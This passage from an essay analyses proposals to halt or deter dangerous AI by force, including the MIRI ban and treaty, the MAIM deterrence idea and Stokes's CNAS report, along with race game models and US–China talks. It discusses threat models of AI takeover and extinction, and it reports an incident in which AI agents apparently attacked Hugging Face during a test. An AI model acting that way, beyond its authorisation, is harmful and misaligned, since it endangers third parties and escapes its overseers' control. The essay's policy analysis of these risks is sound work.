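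Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that they had succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 per cent of the time since 2010, compared with about 8 per cent for violent campaigns. Chenoweth suggested that recent movements were smaller and relied too much on street protests instead of strikes and other forms of non-cooperation, while governments had learned how to divide and watch them.

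Most of the successes were against a country's own government, but after a conquest pacifists would face a foreign one. For campaigns against foreign occupation or for self-determination, Chenoweth and Stephan found only a slight advantage for nonviolence, and none of the nonviolent campaigns for secession succeeded. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, crowds argued with soldiers and radio stations kept broadcasting in secret. This delayed Moscow's plans for about eight months, but the Soviet Union still got the government it wanted.

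The theory behind civil resistance helps explain the difference. The American writer Gene Sharp argued that rulers depend on the people they rule, because somebody has to run the trains, collect the taxes and arrest the dissidents. When enough people refuse to do this work, the ruler loses power. Refusal works best when the ruler needs the people who are refusing, or when the ruler's own soldiers sympathise with them.

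Nazi Germany treated Norway and Poland very differently. In 1942 thousands of Norwegian teachers refused to join a Nazi teachers' union, and the collaborationist government gave up the plan after sending hundreds of them to forced labour in the Arctic. Germany wanted Norway to run smoothly, and it regarded Norwegians as racial kin. In Poland it wanted the land more than the people, and it murdered teachers, priests and officials to destroy the country's leadership, a policy that a strike would not have threatened.

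Technology could put more rulers in the position the Germans held in Poland. A government with machines that could do the work of police, soldiers and most workers would have much less to fear from a general strike, and it would have no conscripts who might refuse to fire. Civil resistance might then do little to prevent permanent tyranny, however well it worked in the twentieth century. A rival state with a nuclear monopoly can also control a country without occupying it or needing its people to cooperate, by threatening to destroy a city unless the country obeys.

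## Proposals to stop dangerous AI by force, and the alternatives

No government is known to have attacked a data centre to stop an AI programme. Since 2023, several writers have argued that states should be ready to use force against AI projects, or should at least study the option. Some want to enforce a worldwide ban because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone. Others want to deter any country from seizing dominance, or to keep China from getting ahead of the United States. An attack that made sense for one of these aims could be useless for another.

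### Enforcing a worldwide ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In March 2023, after an open letter asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, he wrote an essay in *Time* arguing that six months was far too little. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions.

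He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the long computations that produce AI models, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would track every advanced chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster of chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of one. He did not propose using nuclear weapons, and he envisioned states using force to uphold an agreement.

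His argument has four steps.

1. If anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will almost certainly kill everyone.
2. A ban prevents this only if it covers every country.
3. Some country may refuse to join, and nothing short of force may stop it.
4. So the countries that have joined must be willing to use force.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Clark, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, thought the book was especially good at explaining that more intelligent beings tend to want a wider range of things, and that less intelligent beings struggle to guess what those things are. A monkey, for example, could not guess why someone prefers one lampshade to another. Clark is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, and his main question was how anyone could halt a technology whose essential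 equipment is the computer.

MIRI's researchers published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers think GPT-4 needed in 2023. Members would register large clusters of chips, accept inspections and outlaw research aimed at superintelligence. They would put growing pressure on countries that did not join, and use force as a last resort.

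An attack to enforce a ban could remove much more of the danger than the same attack by a state that keeps building AI itself. Suppose five projects each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction, for a total risk of about 41 per cent. If a state destroys one project and lets the other four continue, including its own, the risk falls to about 34 per cent. If a treaty has already shut down the other four, the remaining risk is 10 per cent, and destroying the last project removes all of it, at least until someone rebuilds.

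Russell's plan would have left the West holding the weapon it denied to others. The MIRI treaty also avoids this fault, because the United States and China would give up superintelligence before demanding that anyone else do so.

The comparison with policing is still weak, because a treaty does not bind countries that refuse to sign it. The UN Security Council could make a ban binding on everyone, but any permanent member could veto it. Attackers would also have trouble showing that the people in the data centre were liable to attack. They would not be planning to hurt anyone, and if Yudkowsky is right they would be among the AI's victims. McMahan might hold them liable anyway if they knew the risk and carried on. But the cleaners and electricians would not know the risk, so attackers would have to justify killing them on grounds of necessity.

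That justification depends almost entirely on how likely the catastrophe is. Under the break-even condition, someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent can accept nearly a 50 per cent chance that a very effective strike will cause an equal disaster, while someone who puts it at 1 per cent can accept less than a 1 per cent chance. Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war therefore follows naturally from his near-certainty about extinction. Most AI researchers who worry about extinction put the risk far lower than he does, and for them the same reasoning rules out nearly every strike on a nuclear-armed country.

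### Deterring a bid for dominance

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who invented MAIM, want states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, but they do not ask anyone to stop developing AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reason that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system, and that the system could destroy everyone if the state lost control. The rivals would be in mortal danger either way, so they have a strong reason to sabotage the project, and AI projects are fairly easy to damage. A government that understands this should not try for sole dominance. Hendrycks and his colleagues think the United States and China are already in this position. They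 want to make the situation more stable by building data centres away from cities and by signalling clearly how a response would escalate, with spying and covert cyberattacks coming long before bombs.

They use the same reasoning against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which they argue would be too large to hide and which China would have strong reason to sabotage.

Unlike a nuclear state, which retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, a government following MAIM has to act before the harm, based on its own estimate of a rival's progress. It therefore faces the same false alarms as any government considering preventive war. But it threatens to sabotage a training run rather than to kill millions of people, so Grisez's moral objections to nuclear deterrence have much less force here.

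Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticised MAIM in their RAND commentary, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their objections. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the basic threat is not credible. They also argue that intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack.

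Defenders of MAIM can reply that their plan begins with cyberattacks, which states routinely carry out against each other. This makes the threat more believable but also weaker, because the victim can usually repair the damage and improve its security. An attack big enough to stop a determined government for years would look like the start of a war, and a nuclear-armed rival is least likely to believe that threat. MAIM may still discourage a hurried and reckless project, but it seems much less able to restrain two great powers for decades.

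### Denying China the lead

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank with close links to the government, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes supposes that AGI exists or is about to, without predicting when it will arrive, and asks how it would affect rivalry between the United States and China. He doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, since a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost.

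One of his nine recommendations concerns force. He recommends that the government hold an exercise, based on an imagined scenario, "to test when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project. He also recommends talks with China, better ways to track AI progress, and preparations to copy or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* and Wilkins's (2026) *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* had much blunter headlines and presented Stokes as an advocate of attack. Both articles also reported that he treats AGI as inevitable, although he expressly declines to judge whether it will emerge.

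Stokes discusses what a "laggard state" might do if its rival had AGI. It could infiltrate the rival's systems or attack them through computer networks, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The last option he discusses is destroying data centres with missiles and bombs. He calls this the most dangerous choice, with the greatest risk of escalation, and notes it would cross a major threshold. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, he told an online audience that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should examine such scenarios. He also wants the government to work out what intelligence would justify each more aggressive step.

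Studying an attack is different from proposing one, and can end in a decision not to attack. In his 1960s studies of China's nuclear programme, Robert Johnson considered the option of bombing it, and his work strengthened the case for leaving it alone. Asking in advance how much evidence would justify an attack might help protect against the sort of reasoning that led to the invasion of Iraq. But rivals cannot tell whether a government is studying an attack in order to reject it.

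An opinion article in Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and pointed out that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. It noted that Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of CNAS, later coordinated White House policy on the Indo-Pacific, and it warned that extreme ideas could become official policy when people from the think tank took government jobs. It also warned that the global digital order would collapse if countries could declare each other's supercomputers, chip plants and power grids to be strategic threats.

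The article, which was not a Chinese government statement, exaggerated by treating Stokes's discussion as a call for military strikes, although it mentioned that he had acknowledged the danger of escalation. But its point about the revolving door is fair. In 1969 Chinese leaders could not tell whether Soviet talk of a strike was serious, and they put their nuclear forces on full alert.

TechRadar asked whether China would be equally entitled to bomb American data centres. A rule that let the United States attack to avoid falling behind would also let China attack, and sooner, because American companies lead in most areas of AI. Luban raised this objection to a general licence for preventive war. Fear of losing a lead explains why a government might want to attack, but it does not show that the people in its rival's data centres have done anything wrong.

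The three proposals differ in what the attacker would do with its own AI.

| Proposal | Danger feared | When force comes in | The attacker's own AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban (Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI) | Superintelligence kills everyone, whoever builds it | A country defies the ban after warnings | The attacker has stopped too |
| MAIM (Hendrycks and colleagues) | One state dominates the rest or loses control of its system | A state makes a bid for sole dominance | Development continues, short of such a bid |
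| Scenario exercise (Stokes) | China gains power through AGI | The exercise is meant to find out | Development continues |

This table excludes Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 because Iran was retaliating in its war with the United States and Israel, not trying to stop anyone from building AGI. TechRadar mentions the strikes as evidence that missiles can disable AI systems, and they do show that data centres are easy to damage.

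### What leaders believe

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of Burdette and Demelash's study, applies a list of variables to three scenarios for preventive attack. The variables, which Clark quotes, are the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

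Leaders are most likely to attack when they believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first country to keep its lead. They must also think they can use force without setting off a general war that would be just as bad. Burdette and Demelash write that leaders who believed all this "might roll the iron dice".

There are good reasons for the finding that a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state with a monopoly has seen what AGI can do and may expect it to protect against retaliation. A state that is behind has to attack a stronger rival on worse evidence. If the finding is right, Americans who worry about a war over AGI should worry at least as much about what their own government would do with a lead as about what China would do to catch up. Russell faced the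 temptation to protect a monopoly by force in 1945, when he wanted the United States to issue threats while it alone had atomic bombs.

RAND has run exercises in which officials and experts respond to an imagined crisis over AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one in which players who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This fits Burdette and Demelash's account. The exercise is weak evidence about real leaders, who would have to live with a war, but it suggests that beliefs about AI can change which policies people favor before anyone knows whether those beliefs are true.

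Clark sees a dilemma here for people who advise governments. It seems right to tell leaders how powerful AI may become, but leaders who are convinced may be the ones most willing to attack. He does not think this settles the case for keeping quiet, and it shouldn't, because much depends on what leaders come to believe. A leader who expects superintelligence to give its owner control of the world has a reason to fight for it, but one who expects it to kill its owner has no reason to want it, though she may have a reason to stop others. Advisers are therefore giving leaders the more dangerous part of the argument if they discuss only how powerful AI will be and leave out how hard it may be to control.

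Burdette and Demelash suggest making attacks less attractive by spreading data centres out, protecting them and keeping spare capacity. MAIM, by contrast, works only if each side's projects remain easy to damage. If projects are hard to attack, a state is no longer tempted to strike first, but it also can't stop a rival's bid for dominance. Which of these effects matters more depends on whether the greater danger is a needless war or an AI project that ought to be stopped.

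### Seeing the threshold

All these proposals depend on knowing when a project has become dangerous. The first Soviet atomic test left radioactive traces that an American aircraft collected within days. AGI may leave no comparable sign. Stokes warns that its emergence might be "neither discrete nor observable", in which case governments could disagree about whether it had happened. Satellite images can show a large data centre being built, but not whether the models inside it can design weapons or only answer customers' questions.

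Gradual progress also makes it hard to decide when to attack. Suppose a rival releases 20 models in succession, each slightly better than the last and each with a 5 per cent chance of making a catastrophe unavoidable. A government that thinks 5 per cent is too low to justify a war will not attack over any of them, though the chance that at least one makes a catastrophe unavoidable is about 64 per cent. If it instead attacks at the first model, it has a 95 per cent chance of attacking too early, perhaps over a harmless model.

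The MIRI draft treaty's fixed limit on computing power has the advantage of avoiding guesswork, because a country either stays below the limit or breaks it. But the limit is only a rough measure of danger, and researchers keep finding ways to build more capable AI with the same computing power, so the coalition would have to lower the limit repeatedly or police research as well.

More information would usually help, but not always. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* warns that a country that learned more about a rival's AI might become more worried and more willing to fight. The essay also suggests that AI might greatly improve lie detection, which could let leaders show that they meant to keep a treaty. Such a test could be valuable if it worked, but it would reveal only what leaders intended on the day they took it.

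### What an attack would gain

Bombing would also delay a rival less than many people assume. Modelling of attacks on AI hardware suggests that even extensive destruction would set the rival back roughly one to five years, and no more than about three if the attack came in the last year before superintelligence.

Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and its total doubles every year, so it will add 100 units next year and 200 the year after. An attack destroys 90 units but does not stop the country from building more. After one year it has 110 units, more than before the attack. After two years it has 310, compared with 400 if nobody had attacked. A fast-growing industry replaces most of what it loses, and a longer delay would require a much wider war lasting years.

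The attacked country can also adapt. Its government could take the surviving chips from businesses and give them to a single project, which might leave that project with almost as much computing power as before. Its researchers would still have their knowledge and could keep finding more efficient methods. An attack meant to slow a rival could therefore create the centralised national project the attacker most feared.

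The estimated delay of one to five years depends on forecasts of how fast computing power and software will improve, and there has been no real attack to check it against. A slowdown in chip production would make the delay longer. Still, the pattern matches that of attacks on nuclear programmes, which work best before anyone has good evidence of danger.

For Yudkowsky, a delay of a few years could matter a lot if researchers used it to learn how to control superintelligence, or if the shock of an attack persuaded more countries to join a ban. For a country that only wants to stay ahead, so short a delay seems too little to justify an attack. The attack would turn a commercial rival into an enemy with a grievance, which would probably hurry more and share less information about accidents. Under MAIM, a short delay means that states would have to keep threatening sabotage, and sometimes carry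 it out, until they agreed on something better.

### A race that endangers the winner

Some people who dislike the idea of bombing data centres think the United States should win the race to superintelligence. They usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. But if these assumptions are true, the race is also extremely dangerous.

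If superintelligence would let one country defeat all the others, a rival about to lose the race to build it has a strong reason to attack first. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it if the builders lost control. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it against their own democracy. AI would probably give a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, which is also when its builders would be most likely to lose control. A country that thinks it can win safely is therefore assuming it can control an AI powerful enough to defeat its enemies.

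On this view the two countries face a problem of trust, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. The table gives an example with invented numbers. Each state values safe dominance at 1, survival under its rival's domination at 0.2, and extinction at 0. If one state races alone, there is a 30 per cent chance that it destroys everyone. If both race, that chance rises to 40 per cent, and each is equally likely to win.

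| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| Race | 0.7 | 0.36 |

A state does better to make the same choice as the other state. If the other holds back, for example, holding back is worth 0.9 and racing only 0.7. Holding back is therefore the better choice when the other state is more than about 52 per cent likely to do the same. Inspectors would only have to make cheating somewhat less likely than not, rather than prove that there was no secret project anywhere.

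The result changes if leaders think superintelligence is safer. If they put the danger from racing alone below 10 per cent, racing is worth more than 0.9, and each state does better to race whatever the other does. The argument for restraint therefore depends on both governments taking the danger seriously. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a series of game models. When the models include growing risks that both sides share, such as misuse or loss of control, the two sides can, under some conditions, cooperate to stop the technology from spreading.

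These models treat a country as one player with one set of interests. A company competing for customers, or a leader trying to win an election, may consider a much smaller share of the harm. That makes restraint harder than the table suggests, although a government can at least regulate its own companies without military force.

### Living through a rival's lead

A government might also prepare for a rival to get AGI first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, borrow an idea from nuclear planning. A country whose missiles can ride out an attack and still hit back does not have to fire them at the first alarm. Similarly, a country that could get through a period of being behind in AGI would have less reason to attack a leading rival, or to race ahead without regard to safety.

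This would mean keeping nuclear forces secure against new kinds of attack, protecting networks and essential services, and staying close enough behind to catch up. Stokes's advice to prepare to copy Chinese AGI would fit this plan, but it might involve theft, which would probably harm relations.

A major advantage of this approach is that a country can begin it alone. It doesn't require inspections or trust in the rival's promises, and it addresses the belief that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous, that the first country to build AGI will have a lasting advantage. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* offers some support for the approach. According to the paper, AGI would cause strategic surprise only once its uses were visible and armed forces had built them into their capabilities. This would take time, and a prepared rival could use that time.

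Riding out a rival's lead is a good answer to Stokes's problem, but it would not work if AGI improved itself so quickly that the leader became unbeatable within months. It also does nothing to prevent human extinction, the danger that most concerns Yudkowsky and MIRI.

### Treaties and talks

In 2022, Elias Carayannis and John Draper proposed that states adopt a Universal Global Peace Treaty before superintelligence arrives. The treaty would end existing wars and commit states not to start new ones. Carayannis and Draper feared that a state might use superintelligence to fight for world domination, or that a superintelligence might do so on its own behalf. They thought both dangers were greater while governments still treated war as normal.

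This proposal is the closest in the AI debate to Ryan's war abolitionism. The obvious objection is that states renounced war in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 and were fighting the Second World War eleven years later, and the UN Charter already forbids most of what the new treaty would. Because of the commitment problem, a promise not to fight also does little to reassure a country that fears its rival will soon be strong enough to break it. A peace treaty would be more useful alongside limits on AI that each side could check.

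The United States and China have started with a much smaller step. Their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. On 25 September, after another summit, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The two governments described the dialogue differently. According to the American account, both had agreed on the term "super intelligence", but Reuters reported that Beijing merely valued Washington's use of it, and China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement.

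The agreement does not limit anyone's AI, and it includes no inspections. A channel for incidents could still prevent a war caused by a misunderstanding. If a system built by an American company attacked Chinese computers without orders, for example, China might take it for an act of the American government unless someone could explain quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line for a similar reason in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and took nine more years to agree on the first limits to their nuclear arsenals. Governments may not have that much time with AI, but talks that begin with accidents at least give both sides practice in discussing the dangers of AI.

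### How AI differs from the bomb

Private companies build most advanced AI and sell it to the public, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons in secret for war. A data centre that trains a dangerous model may also handle hospital records, bank payments and schoolwork. An attack on it would then harm many people who have no connection with the danger, including some in the attacker's own country. Private development also gives governments an alternative to force, since a state worried about its own laboratories can license them, inspect them or shut them down before asking a rival to do the same.

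A trained model is also a file, so bombing the machines that run it would not destroy copies that its owners or thieves have stored elsewhere. Israel could be fairly sure in 2007 that it had destroyed Syria's reactor, but nobody could be as sure of having destroyed every copy of a model. If thieves or terrorists had one, attacking the state that built the model would not remove the danger. As Perry World House points out, much of the harm AI can do comes from information, such as weapon-making instructions that used to be hard to find.

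The most important difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI could endanger its own builder. A state could expect its bombs to stay in storage until someone ordered their use, but AI systems have already done things their builders did not intend. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that a swarm of its own agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test that July. The incident makes loss of control harder to dismiss as purely theoretical, though it did not come close to threatening civilisation and does not show that superintelligence would kill anyone.

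If superintelligence is as dangerous to its builders as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a rival government has a selfish reason to stop building it, and convincing evidence of the danger could do more than bombs to persuade it. American negotiators could not make this argument to Stalin in 1946, because a Soviet atomic bomb would not act against the Soviet Union. He had every reason to want one, and the only ways to stop him were to offer him something better or to threaten him. A government would need the same evidence of AI's danger to justify an attack, and it should show that evidence to the rival before attacking.
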